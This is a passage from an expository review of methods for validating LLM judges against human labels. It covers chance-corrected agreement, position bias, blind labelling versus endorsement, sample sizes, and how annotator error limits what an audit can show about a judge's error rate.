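*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares these kinds of measurement using about 541,000 judgements by 21 models from nine providers. The models chose between two answers in each of three existing collections. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct answers, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

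On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this gap of 34 to 41 points "kappa deflation" and present it as how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability.

Chance correction explains only part of the gap between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48. MT-Bench has three possible labels (first answer, second answer or tie), so chance agreement is about one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which Norman and colleagues left out of raw agreement but apparently kept in kappa. The original MT-Bench results support this explanation. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons without ties but only 66% with ties, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. Two human experts agreed in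 63% to 67% of comparisons with ties, or a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50. The judges' low kappas therefore partly reflect how hard it is for anyone to agree on these preferences.

Uneven labels raise chance agreement, so the paper is also wrong to say that balanced labels raised it on MT-Bench and caused the large gap there. Its practical advice holds despite these problems, because a reader who sees only "85% agreement" can't know how ties were handled or how much agreement chance would have produced.

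Choosing a judge by its results on one collection is also risky. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had top-three kappas on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and Opus fell to fourth on RewardBench. The ranks change partly because the kappas on MT-Bench are close together, so small differences move a judge several places. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged much more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88.

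Norman and colleagues ran judges three to five times on the same items and measured how well each agreed with itself, using Krippendorff's alpha. They also swapped the order of the two answers to look for position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second. Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement on MT-Bench, at 0.99, but also the strongest position bias. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items, so it was reliably repeating the same mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of this pattern.

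Length bias, an older worry about judges, looked minor in the study by Norman and colleagues. The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was at most about 0.01 for every model, although they tested only one prompt format. They ran the study in March and April 2026 and suppressed the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so newer judges, or the same ones with reasoning switched on, may behave differently.

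From these results they derive a minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside any raw agreement figure, and treat it as the headline.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with randomness turned down and stored answers disabled.
4. Test it on at least two collections, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
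5. If self-agreement is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The research group can follow the first and third steps unchanged. Its judge evaluates one claim at a time, so there are no answers to swap, but the group could shuffle the supporting passages and check whether the verdict changes. The group should also report sensitivity and specificity, which the protocol doesn't require. Otherwise it could report a kappa of 0.44 without finding out that its judge misses half of the unsupported claims.

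## How judges of research outputs have been checked in practice

A person can check one citation by reading a sentence and a passage, but has to read thousands of words to check a research report. Published checks of judges therefore vary a good deal with the kind of output. Some teams have several people label each item, some have one person do it, and some compare the judge only with another model.

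### Long research reports

A judge of a research report usually decides whether the report meets each criterion on a list. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions and graded 303 reports from three commercial research agents. Nine expert annotators supplied the reference labels, and three models acted as judges. Most of the project's "experts" needed only a strong science or engineering background and some familiarity with the subject.

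The judges chose between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", and Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with *macro-F1*. For a single label, F1 is

F1 = 2 × (items both raters gave the label) / (items the judge gave it + items the person gave it)

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores across all labels. In the research group's audit, F1 is 0.94 for "sufficient" and 0.87 for "insufficient", so macro-F1 is 0.91. The judges in *ResearchRubrics* scored only 0.53 to 0.57 with three labels, and 0.72 to 0.76 when "partially satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". Part of that gain was automatic, because merging two labels removes every disagreement between them. *ResearchRubrics* puts the best human agreement at least 12 to 17 points above the best judge's.

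The judges and annotators disagreed at a slightly higher rate on criteria about citations and the synthesis of information than on other criteria. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to decide whether a reference or argument is adequate. The wording of the criteria mattered more. Including short examples in a criterion raised macro-F1 by one to three points, but having a model rewrite the criteria at greater length lowered it by about 20 points.

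*DRBench Pro* (2026) also found that two labels gave better agreement than three. It compared three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 verdicts, but these came from only 12 reports, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

For overall quality, *DRBench Pro* had three experts independently rate the breadth, depth and quality of 72 reports from 1 to 10, and used their average as the reference. An average is steadier than one person's rating, but it hides disagreement, which can be large. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), human experts comparing pairs of reports agreed on only 68% of their preferences. *DeepResearch Bench* removed the tasks with the least consistent expert ratings before calculating two of its four measures of how well automatic scores match human ones. This makes the reference more consistent but excludes the reports that are hardest to judge.

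*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, 2026) derived its criteria from reports written by human experts and found that even the strongest research agents met fewer than half of them. A judge can still misapply a criterion that every expert would accept, so the verdicts need a separate check. Peng and colleagues provide one with their doubly labelled collection, which includes items from both *DeepResearch Bench II* and *ResearchRubrics*.

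### Five people endorsing one judge

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had more people check far fewer reports. They had built a research agent called DualGraph and used a model to score its reports for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. To check the model's scoring, they randomly chose five reports from DualGraph and five from OpenAI's research agent, with 254 criteria in total.

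Five annotators with research experience read the anonymised reports alongside the judge's score and reasoning for each criterion. They marked each score, with its reasoning, as "reasonable" or "unreasonable", without first scoring the reports themselves.

All five endorsed the judge on 225 of the 254 criteria (88.6%), and 1,238 of their 1,270 individual marks (97.5%) were "reasonable". Gwet's AC1 was 0.95. Shi and colleagues call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

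In their counts, the 32 "unreasonable" marks fell on 29 criteria, so at least 26 of those criteria had only one objector. This implies a multi-rater kappa between 0.02 and 0.07, meaning the annotators agreed on which verdicts were unreasonable barely more often than chance would predict. AC1 is high because almost every mark was "reasonable". The check shows that people who can see the judge's explanation rarely object to its verdicts, and that a majority objected to at most one. But it provides little evidence that the annotators could tell a good verdict from a bad one.

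### Comparing one model with another

Another model can label far more items than people can. *RubricAtlas* (2026) had two model judges grade the same 989 reports. They agreed on 85.4% of 81,469 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.71. The second judge was stricter. It answered "yes" 48% of the time, compared with 56% for the first, and scored reports 8 points lower on average.

The two judges still ranked the research agents in nearly the same order. Of the 36 pairs of agents that the first judge separated by more than one point, the second reversed only one. Either judge could therefore be used to find the better of two clearly different agents. But the research group wants to know what share of its claims have enough evidence, and two judges like these would give different estimates of that share.

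The choice of judge can affect the result when two systems score close together. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judges on reports about AI research, using 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or giving enough depth. The gap between the top two research agents was statistically significant in one judge's scores (p = 0.003) but not in the other's (p = 0.22).

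These comparisons show how much a result depends on the choice of judge, but they can't show which judge is right because they use no human labels.

### Cited claims

The largest comparison with people used sentences with citations, the output most similar to the research group's items. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) took answers from 45 entries to a contest for systems that search for documents and cite them. For each sentence, GPT-4o and a human assessor trained by the US standards agency NIST judged whether the first passage cited gave full, partial or no support.

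On 22 topics, the assessors labelled the sentences without seeing GPT-4o's label. On another 14, they saw it first:

| | Blind | GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence–passage pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label from both | 56% | 72% |
| Kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Assessors' "no support" labels | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-4o's "no support" labels | 18% | 19% |

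The topics differed, so showing the label may not explain the whole 16-point gap. In both conditions, the assessors were stricter than GPT-4o, and much of the disagreement in the blind condition was over pairs that GPT-4o labelled "partial support". As in *RubricAtlas*, the rankings were more stable than the individual verdicts. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores for the systems and the assessors' scores was above 0.79 in each condition.

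Each pair had only one human label, so when GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, the agreement figures couldn't show which was wrong. Thakur and colleagues therefore sampled 537 of the disagreements and had an independent person label them from scratch. In the blind condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original assessor 31%, and chose the third label in the remaining 18%. The split was similar where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's label, at 52% for GPT-4o and 37% for the assessor.

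Some of the assessors' errors were obvious. One answer said that a singer and her boyfriend had both been 19 when they dated, and the cited passage said the same, but the assessor chose "no support". In another case, the assessor chose "full support" for a sentence about a relationship that the passage didn't appear to mention. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or overlooking the end of a sentence.

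Thakur and colleagues conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task. The recheck supports a narrower conclusion, that when a judge disagrees with one assessor, the judge is often not the one mistaken. The independent recheck was also done by a single annotator, whose threshold differed from those of both the original assessors and GPT-4o. This annotator chose "full support" for half of the disputed pairs, whereas the original assessors chose "no support" for 47% and GPT-4o chose "partial support" for about half. Nobody rechecked the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had agreed.

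Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used several annotators from the start in *Verified Misguidance*. They had GPT-4o-mini grade 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. It classified each question and source, and scored how faithfully the citing sentence reflected the source from 1 to 5. By its scores, 30.6% of the citations distorted their sources.

For each of the judge's five tasks, three people independently labelled 200 items. The judge's kappa against their majority vote ranged from 0.79 to 0.88, and Krippendorff's alpha among the three people was at least 0.81. The agreement among the three people matters as much as the judge's agreement with them, because it shows that trained readers can apply these categories consistently, and a study with one annotator could not have measured it.

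The check is weaker evidence about the 30.6% figure, which counts every citation with a score of 1 or 2 as a failure. That figure depends on how often the judge puts a citation on the wrong side of that cutoff, which a kappa for the whole scale doesn't measure. Seo and colleagues also stratified the sample, setting how many items came from each group, so agreement across all the citations could differ. A majority vote also settles a two-to-one split without anyone going back to the source.

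### Answers that rely on weak sources

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models treat a claim as independently supported when several pages repeat it from one unreliable source. It uses 100 scenarios about invented people and places. In one, every page gives the same founding date for a town, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. A model fails if its answer presents the date as established fact.

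The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the answer and labels the claim as established, hedged, traced to a weak origin, or absent. It only has to recognise how strongly the answer states the claim, which is much easier than deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. The researchers had already settled that question when they built the scenario.

Stronger model judges agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 97.8% to 98.3% of decisions about whether an answer treated the claim as established. Jiao and colleagues also had people audit the judge blind and had blinded annotators recheck the scenarios. Rechecking the scenarios matters because if a scenario were faulty, the result would be wrong even if the judge read the answer perfectly.

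The judge's few errors make little difference to the main finding. Seven of the twelve models failed on 29% to 96% of the scenarios, and the other five on 0% to 5%. Using stronger judges changed the commercial models' failure rates by at most about one percentage point. But Jiao and colleagues describe the rates for two open-weight Qwen models as lower bounds, which suggests that the judge missed more failures in those models' answers.

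### Replications and whole papers

Grading a replication takes much more reading. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. A judge examined the code and results and decided whether each of thousands of small requirements was met. To test judges, the team graded five partial replications by hand, a set they called JudgeEval. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83 against those grades.

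JudgeEval treats one set of human grades as correct, so the 0.83 score reflects any mistakes the graders made as well as the judge's. It also doesn't measure how often a second expert would have graded the same code differently. JudgeEval includes only five replications, so it covers a narrow range of papers and coding styles, however many requirements each replication contains.

Human judgments are an even less stable reference for whole papers. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

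An automated reviewer can therefore match human performance without being very accurate. Lu, Lu, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, tested a reviewer based on GPT-4o on 500 conference submissions. Its balanced accuracy in predicting the accept-or-reject decisions was 0.65, close to the 0.66 they calculated for human reviewers from the NeurIPS experiment, though the two figures come from different conferences. GPT-4o is now old, and a newer model might predict decisions better, but a committee's decision would still be a poor measure of a paper's quality.

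### Where checks are weakest

Teams are most tempted to skip human checks when qualified people are hard to find. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* examined this problem in languages with little digital text. Its search found 650 papers on model judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate outputs in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of the 33 concerned tasks such as translation and summarisation, not research outputs.

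The survey found that researchers tended to trust the judges too much and usually relied on a single model. It lists only one paper that combined the verdicts of several judges. Its standard for human validation was modest, since a paper qualified if it compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. A paper could therefore qualify by checking its judge in a widely spoken language, even if the judge also graded text in a language that nobody on the team could read.

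The same problem can arise in specialised research. If the annotator can follow the claims about software but not those about chemistry, auditing the software claims gives little evidence of whether the judge's verdicts on the chemistry are right.

Google issued guidance on auditing judges in October 2026. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, the guidance advises teams to run the judge repeatedly on the same output, compare it with human experts using chance-corrected measures, and use more than one judge. Google warns that a lenient judge can look accurate when most test items are valid, as in the uneven audit described earlier. It also suggests giving each criterion to a separate evaluator, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for factual accuracy.

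Two models can agree because they share a tendency, and not because their judgments are correct. In the TREC work, Thakur and colleagues gave the 537 disputed pairs to a second model, Llama 3.1. It agreed with GPT-4o far more than the independent person did, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.46 in the two conditions, compared with 0.29 and 0.27. Both models tended to choose "partial support". These results are a reason for caution about Google's claim that agreement between at least two models can help teams spot problems without immediate human review. The guidance, as Lagonsin describes it, also recommends comparison with human experts but doesn't specify how many should label each item.

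### Which outputs several people have labelled

A study with nine annotators may still have only one label per item if the annotators divided the items among themselves. The table therefore shows the number of human judgements per item in the main checks.

| Output | Human judgements per item |
|---|---|
| Criteria for research reports | Two independent labels, with disputes re-examined (Peng and colleagues) |
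| Overall quality of research reports | Three independent ratings (*DRBench Pro*) |
| Judge's scores for research reports | Five endorsements, but no independent scores (Shi and colleagues) |
| Faithfulness of citations | Three independent labels, settled by majority vote (Seo and colleagues) |
| Support for cited sentences | One label, plus a second for 537 disagreements (Thakur and colleagues) |
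| Replications of papers | One set of grades (JudgeEval) |
| Whole papers | Decisions by two committees, for the NeurIPS submissions only |

Several people have independently labelled citations and the separate criteria of a research report. For replications, JudgeEval has only one set of grades, and for whole papers, the repeated human decisions mainly show how often people disagree. The research group's claims are most like the cited sentences, for which both kinds of evidence exist. But the group's audit has only one label per item, and nobody rechecked the 16 disagreements, so it has less evidence than Thakur and colleagues had.

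## What an audit by one annotator establishes

The research group's audit of 200 items directly supports one statement: the judge would give the same label as this annotator on about 92% of the 2,000 claims. In symbols, the audit estimates

*A* = P( *J*(*x*) = *H*(*x*) )

where *x* is a random item from the collection, *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict and *H*(*x*) is this person's label. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula. *A* also holds only for the conditions of the audit, since another annotator, a reworded criterion or claims from another field could all change it.

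Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about this limit in *CAUSALVERIFY*. Their benchmark tests whether language models can carry out causal analyses in economics. Four models voted on the reference labels for 259 published papers. One annotator read 30 of the papers and recorded the method and the direction of the effect without seeing the models' votes. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as "agreement between human and consensus, not inter-annotator reliability". One person's labels can't show how often a second person would have read the same papers differently.

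### Problems that one annotator can find

Even an imperfect annotator can find large faults. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, used three models to judge whether the sources cited in answers about brain imaging supported the claims. The researchers' software rejected the format of some verdicts from one judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 30% of the items seemed to be unjudged. The researchers recovered 320 verdicts from the stored outputs. If a fault affects 30% of a collection, a random sample of 20 items has less than a one in a thousand chance of missing it.

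An audit can also reveal that a judge's label doesn't mean what its name suggests. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, used GPT-4o-mini to label chatbots' responses to harmful requests. One of the two authors scored 200 responses as 0, 0.5 or 1 without seeing the judge's labels. The judge's label for an inadequate refusal seemed to correspond to 0.5, but of the 77 responses with that label, the annotator scored 57 as 0, only 3 as 0.5 and 17 as 1. A mismatch this large is unlikely to be due only to how one person scores. The authors therefore used the judge only to separate failures from non-failures, where it agreed with the annotator on 80% of responses.

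If there are enough disagreements, their direction shows whether the judge is stricter or more lenient than the annotator. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to judge whether models had answered questions about medical images correctly. One author, who is not a medical expert, labelled 200 free-text answers blind and agreed with the judge on 96.5%. The judge was stricter in six of the seven disagreements. Gemini 3 Flash judged the same answers and was more lenient than the annotator in 15 of its 16 disagreements.

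If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 1 would occur in fewer than one in a thousand audits, but one at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would occur in about one in eight. Gemini 3 Flash is therefore clearly more lenient than this person, while the evidence that GPT-5-mini is stricter is weak. In the research group's audit, the split was 10 to 6. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven nearly half the time, so the group can't tell which of the two is more lenient.

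Disagreements can also cluster in one kind of item. All seven disagreements in the medical audit fell within four of the 17 question types, two of which asked about organs and positions. Zhang and colleagues found a tighter cluster when they audited a second judge, which reads the estimated effect from the output of a statistical program. The annotator found an effect to compare in 44 of 50 outputs and agreed with the judge on whether the output passed in 39 of those 44. All five disagreements came from event studies, which measure how something changes around a particular date. Some of those outputs gave the total effect over several days, whereas the benchmark expected the effect per day. The team can therefore tell which instruction to clarify.

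Such clusters need a follow-up sample, because each type of item has few labels. On the worst type of question in the medical audit, the judge and annotator agreed on 8 of 11 answers, and the 95% interval for their agreement rate runs from 39% to 94%.

### Blind labelling or endorsement

An annotator's labels are a much weaker check on the judge if the annotator has already seen the judge's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers tagged 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using a list of 20 themes. Five workers tagged each quote, and a theme became one of the quote's reference labels if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw tags suggested by a language model.

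GPT-4's tags had an average F1 of 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The scores rose because the reference labels had moved towards the models' answers, which hadn't changed. One theme, "basing decisions on data", went from 4 quotes to 19.

Combining five people's choices into each reference label didn't prevent this, and neither did telling workers that the suggestions came from AI. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence but were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

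The effect probably won't be the same size in every audit. The themes were subjective, and the unaided workers often disagreed with one another, so many of them may have had no firm view. Schroeder and colleagues didn't test experts, but the TREC assessors, who had professional training, also agreed with GPT-4o more often when they saw its label first. Judging sufficiency involves many borderline cases, where a suggested answer is likely to have the most influence.

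Some published audits use both procedures. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that answer questions about the works of five Chinese prose writers. One annotator independently scored 200 answers from 0 to 3 and agreed with the judge on whether the answer was broadly correct in 82% of cases. The annotator then marked "agree" or "disagree" on 2,000 of the judge's verdicts about evidence, accepting 91.2% of the 1,000 about whether the retrieved text covered a required passage and 88.4% of the 1,000 about whether a retrieved passage supported the answer. Seeing the judge's verdicts may have raised these two figures, but the evidence questions were also simpler than scoring a whole answer, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

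Chen and colleagues relied on endorsement alone, checking a random 20% of their judged results (272 items) by hand against the recorded verdicts. They confirmed 261 (96%). All 11 changes concerned whether a source supported a claim, and in nine, the judge had called a source unrelated where they found partial support. They conclude that the judges were too strict and that the reported improvement in citations is therefore conservative.

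That conclusion doesn't follow, because their headline rate counts only full support. Changing a verdict from "unrelated" to "partial" doesn't affect the rate. Only one change, from full support to partial, could affect it, and that would lower it. The audit suggests that few of the judges' mistakes affect the headline rate, but people who could see each verdict may have missed some.

An endorsement check is still useful for learning why a judge reached its verdict. The research group can run one and still measure agreement independently if its annotator labels every item blind, saves the labels, and only then reads the judge's explanations for the 16 disagreements. It should calculate agreement from the saved labels, even if the annotator later changes their mind.

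### Which items to label, and how many

A random sample is the simplest way to estimate overall agreement, but it contains few examples of whichever verdict is rare. The alternative is to sample equal numbers of the judge's passes and rejections, then reweight the results.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues balanced theirs. In the pathology collection, the judge passed only 17.95% of the open answers, so a random sample of 100 would have contained about 18 passes. They used 50 passes and 50 rejections instead. The annotator agreed with 49 of the passes and would have passed 3 of the rejected answers. The estimated share of all open answers that the annotator would pass is therefore

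0.1795 × 49/50 + 0.8205 × 3/50 = 22.5%

or 4.6 points more than the judge passed.

Without reweighting, a balanced sample can make the judge look much better than it is. In the pathology sample, the judge passed 49 of the 52 answers that the annotator would pass, which looks like a sensitivity of 94%. In the full collection, rejections outnumber passes by more than four to one, so the mistakes among them add up, and the estimated sensitivity falls to 78%. Even that figure depends on only three answers. The 95% interval for the share of rejected answers that the annotator would pass runs from 1.3% to 16.5%, which puts sensitivity anywhere between about 57% and 94%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sensibly don't report sensitivity for the balanced sample. (Their text also says that the annotator overturned 94% of the judge's rejections, but the counts show that 94% is the share the annotator confirmed.)

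A team can also choose mostly hard items, which finds more problems but gives a poor estimate of the overall rate. In the audit of 30 economics papers, the four models had reached only weak agreement, or none, on 21 papers (70%), compared with 45% of the collection. The annotator's label for the method matched the models' consensus on 18 of the 30 papers (60%). It matched on all nine papers where at least three models had agreed, and on 9 of the 16 where only two had. The other five had no consensus label. The match rate for the whole collection is therefore probably higher than 60%.

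Sample size limits what even a perfect result can show. Suppose the judge and annotator agreed on all 100 randomly sampled items. If their true rate of disagreement were *p*, the chance of seeing no disagreements would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the rate. At that rate, the judge and annotator could still disagree on about 60 of the research group's 2,000 claims.

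This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of items. A clean sample of 200 gives a bound of 1.5%, and a bound of 1% requires about 300 items. The same limit applies to each part of an audit. The medical annotator agreed with the judge on all 40 answers from the model DeepSeek-VL2, but the 95% interval for that agreement extends down to 91%.

### Who does the labelling

An author is often the easiest annotator to recruit, and one author did the labelling in both the medical audit and the audit of harmful requests. Authors know what they meant by a criterion, and the same understanding probably shaped the judge's prompt, so their agreement with the judge is good evidence that the judge follows the team's intentions. An outsider with only the written criterion is a harder test, because ambiguous wording can lead them to a different answer.

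Authors also have a stake in the result. Blind labelling prevents them from copying the judge, but they may still favour the answer that helps their paper, especially if they can tell which system produced an output. The research group can reduce this risk by removing the AI agents' names from the claims before labelling.

Whether the annotator needs expertise depends on the task. The medical judge had a reference answer for each question, so it mainly had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. For example, "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged" counts as correct if the reference answer is "heart". A layperson can often make this comparison but may not notice that two similar terms refer to different structures, and no clinician reviewed the labels. Deciding whether a methods section supports a claim about chemistry requires more background. On such a task, agreement between a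 judge and a layperson may show only that both found the passage convincing.

The judge's apparent accuracy can also depend on how well the annotator knows the scoring rules. Broadwater and Broadwater ran an earlier audit before their annotator had trained on these rules, and agreement was 74.1%. In a separate audit after the training, agreement was 79.0% under the same definition of failure. Because the audits were separate, training may not explain the whole difference.

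An annotator's confidence ratings are a poor substitute for a second annotator's labels. The annotator in the later audit was highly confident in 199 of 200 labels but disagreed with the judge on 40 responses, so the ratings were almost no help in finding doubtful labels. A more specific question worked better for Zhang and colleagues, whose annotator flagged 15 of the 50 program outputs as containing more than one number that could plausibly be the answer.

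The main audits compare as follows:

| Audit | Who labelled | Saw the judge's verdict? | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods in economics papers (Zhang and colleagues) | One annotator, not identified | No | 30, mostly hard | 60% |
| Answers about Chinese prose (Wu and colleagues) | One annotator, not identified | No | 200, random | 82% |
| Evidence for those answers (Wu and colleagues) | The same annotator | Yes | 2,000, random | 91% and 88% |
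| Medical image questions (Khanmohammadi and colleagues) | One author, not a medical expert | No | 200, balanced | 96.5% |
| Brain-imaging results (Chen and colleagues) | The research team; number of people not stated | Yes | 272, random | 96% |
| Responses to harmful requests (Broadwater and Broadwater) | One author | No | 200 | 80% |

These percentages don't rank the judges, because the audits were run differently. The medical and brain-imaging audits have almost the same result, but only the medical annotator worked blind, so that 96.5% is stronger evidence of agreement. The economics audit has the lowest figure partly because its sample was deliberately difficult. It also compares the annotator with a vote of four models instead of a single judge.

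### Labelling the same items again

If the research group can't find a second annotator, it can measure the first one's consistency by asking them to label some of the items again. A delay of a few weeks helps, because people who remember their earlier answers may repeat them.

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) measured how consistently experts repeat their own scores. Five researchers in AI for chemistry rated an AI assistant's answers to 35 questions, five of them repeats, for qualities such as completeness and relevance. On the repeated questions, the experts gave the same score both times in 82% of cases on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. They changed nearly one score in five even though written definitions stayed on the screen. The estimate is rough because only five questions were repeated.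 Memory may also have made the experts look more consistent than they were, since Granqvist and colleagues don't mention a delay between the two ratings.

Inconsistency limits how well any judge can do. Suppose an annotator has a usual answer for each item but departs from it at random with probability *e*. Two rounds of labels will then match with probability

(1 − *e*)² + *e*²

If the group's annotator matched 90% of the earlier labels, *e* would be about 5%. Even a judge that always gave the annotator's usual answer would then agree with a single round of labels only about 95% of the time. Some of the 8% disagreement in the group's audit could therefore come from the annotator's lapses, and relabelling would help the group estimate how much.

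Having the annotator label the same items again wouldn't show whether their usual answer is correct. Someone who always accepts a relevant passage as sufficient could match their earlier labels perfectly and make the same mistake each time. Similarly, the four candidate judges in the drug-discovery study had overall kappas between 0.76 and 0.92 across three runs, but that consistency doesn't show that their judgments were correct.

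### When an audit lapses

An audit is evidence about the specific verdicts that were compared with the annotator's labels, and rerunning the same judge can change those verdicts. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues reran their judge on the same 200 answers with the same prompt, 5.5% of its labels changed and agreement with the annotator fell from 96.5% to 93.0%. The research group should therefore audit the stored verdicts behind its 70% headline figure rather than verdicts from a new run.

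Switching to a new judge can change the headline pass rate much more. The annotator passed 52.5% of the 200 medical answers, while GPT-5-mini passed 50.0%, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 54.5% and Gemini 3 Flash passed 59.5%. All three judges agreed with the annotator on at least 92% of the answers, but replacing GPT-5-mini with Gemini 3 Flash would have raised the pass rate by 9.5 points. Teams can't always avoid switching judges, because providers withdraw models. Two of the models that Zhang and colleagues evaluated were no longer available by the time they finished their paper.

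A new prompt needs a check for the same reason. Rewording the medical judge's instructions changed no more labels than rerunning the judge did, but Peng and colleagues' strict prompt changed one model's accuracy by nearly 12 points. The effect of a particular change is hard to predict.

With blind labels, the group can run that test without new annotation. It runs the new judge or prompt on the same 200 claims and compares the verdicts with the existing labels, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did with their three judges. An endorsement is harder to reuse, because the annotator only assessed the old judge's verdict and explanation. If the group adjusts the prompt until it scores well on all 200 claims, they are no longer a fair test, so the group would need to set some labelled claims aside for the final check.

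The old labels don't help when the system under evaluation changes, because the new outputs may contain problems that the old ones didn't. The drug-discovery assistant, for example, keeps gaining new tools, and an audit from before a tool was added contains no answers that use it. If the research group's AI agents started supporting their claims with charts instead of passages, the group's audit would provide no evidence about how well the judge reads charts. The annotator could label 50 of the new claims in about five hours. Those labels would be enough to reveal a gross failure, but not to distinguish 92% agreement from 88%.

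## Why agreement with one annotator leaves the judge's error rate unknown

The research group wants to know how often its judge is wrong. Its audit measured how often the judge differs from one person. To get from one to the other, the group has to reason like this:

1. The judge gave the same label as the annotator on 92% of the claims.
2. The annotator's labels are correct.
3. So the judge is correct on 92% of the claims.

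If the annotator never made a mistake, every disagreement would be an error by the judge, every agreement would be a correct verdict, and the judge's error rate would be 8%. But hardly anyone would claim that the annotator is always right. Most people would say that the annotator is mostly right, and this premise supports a much weaker conclusion than the one they would expect, that the judge is right about 92% of the time.

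### What a disagreement rate is made of

Suppose that each claim has one correct label, which is doubtful for borderline claims but makes the arithmetic possible. The judge and the annotator agree if both are right and disagree if exactly one is wrong. Because there are only two labels, they also agree if both are wrong.

Let *D* be the rate of disagreement, *e*<sub>J</sub> the judge's error rate and *e*<sub>H</sub> the annotator's. Let *s* be the rate of *shared errors*, the items on which both are wrong. The judge alone is wrong on a share *e*<sub>J</sub> − *s* of the items, and the annotator alone on a share *e*<sub>H</sub> − *s*. Together these make up all the disagreements:

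*D* = (*e*<sub>J</sub> − *s*) + (*e*<sub>H</sub> − *s*) = *e*<sub>J</sub> + *e*<sub>H</sub> − 2*s*

The judge's error rate is therefore

*e*<sub>J</sub> = *D* − *e*<sub>H</sub> + 2*s*

The audit measures *D* and neither of the other two terms. However, *s* can't be negative, and it can't exceed either rater's error rate, so

|*D* − *e*<sub>H</sub>| ≤ *e*<sub>J</sub> ≤ *D* + *e*<sub>H</sub>

In the group's audit, *D* is 8%. If the annotator is wrong on 5% of the claims, the judge's error rate can be anywhere from 3% to 13%. On the 200 audited claims, the annotator would have made 10 mistakes, and the judge's total depends on how many of them it shares:

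| Annotator's mistakes that the judge shares | Disagreements in which the judge is wrong | Judge's errors in total | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 6 | 3% |
| 5 of 10 | 11 of 16 | 16 | 8% |
| 10 of 10 | 16 of 16 | 26 | 13% |

With an imperfect annotator, the 8% that the group would report is the judge's true error rate only if the judge shares exactly half of the annotator's mistakes. It is too low only if the judge shares more than half. If the two made mistakes independently, *s* would be *e*<sub>J</sub> × *e*<sub>H</sub>, and the judge's error rate would be about 3.3%. The judge would then be more accurate than the annotator, and the reported error rate would be more than twice the true one.

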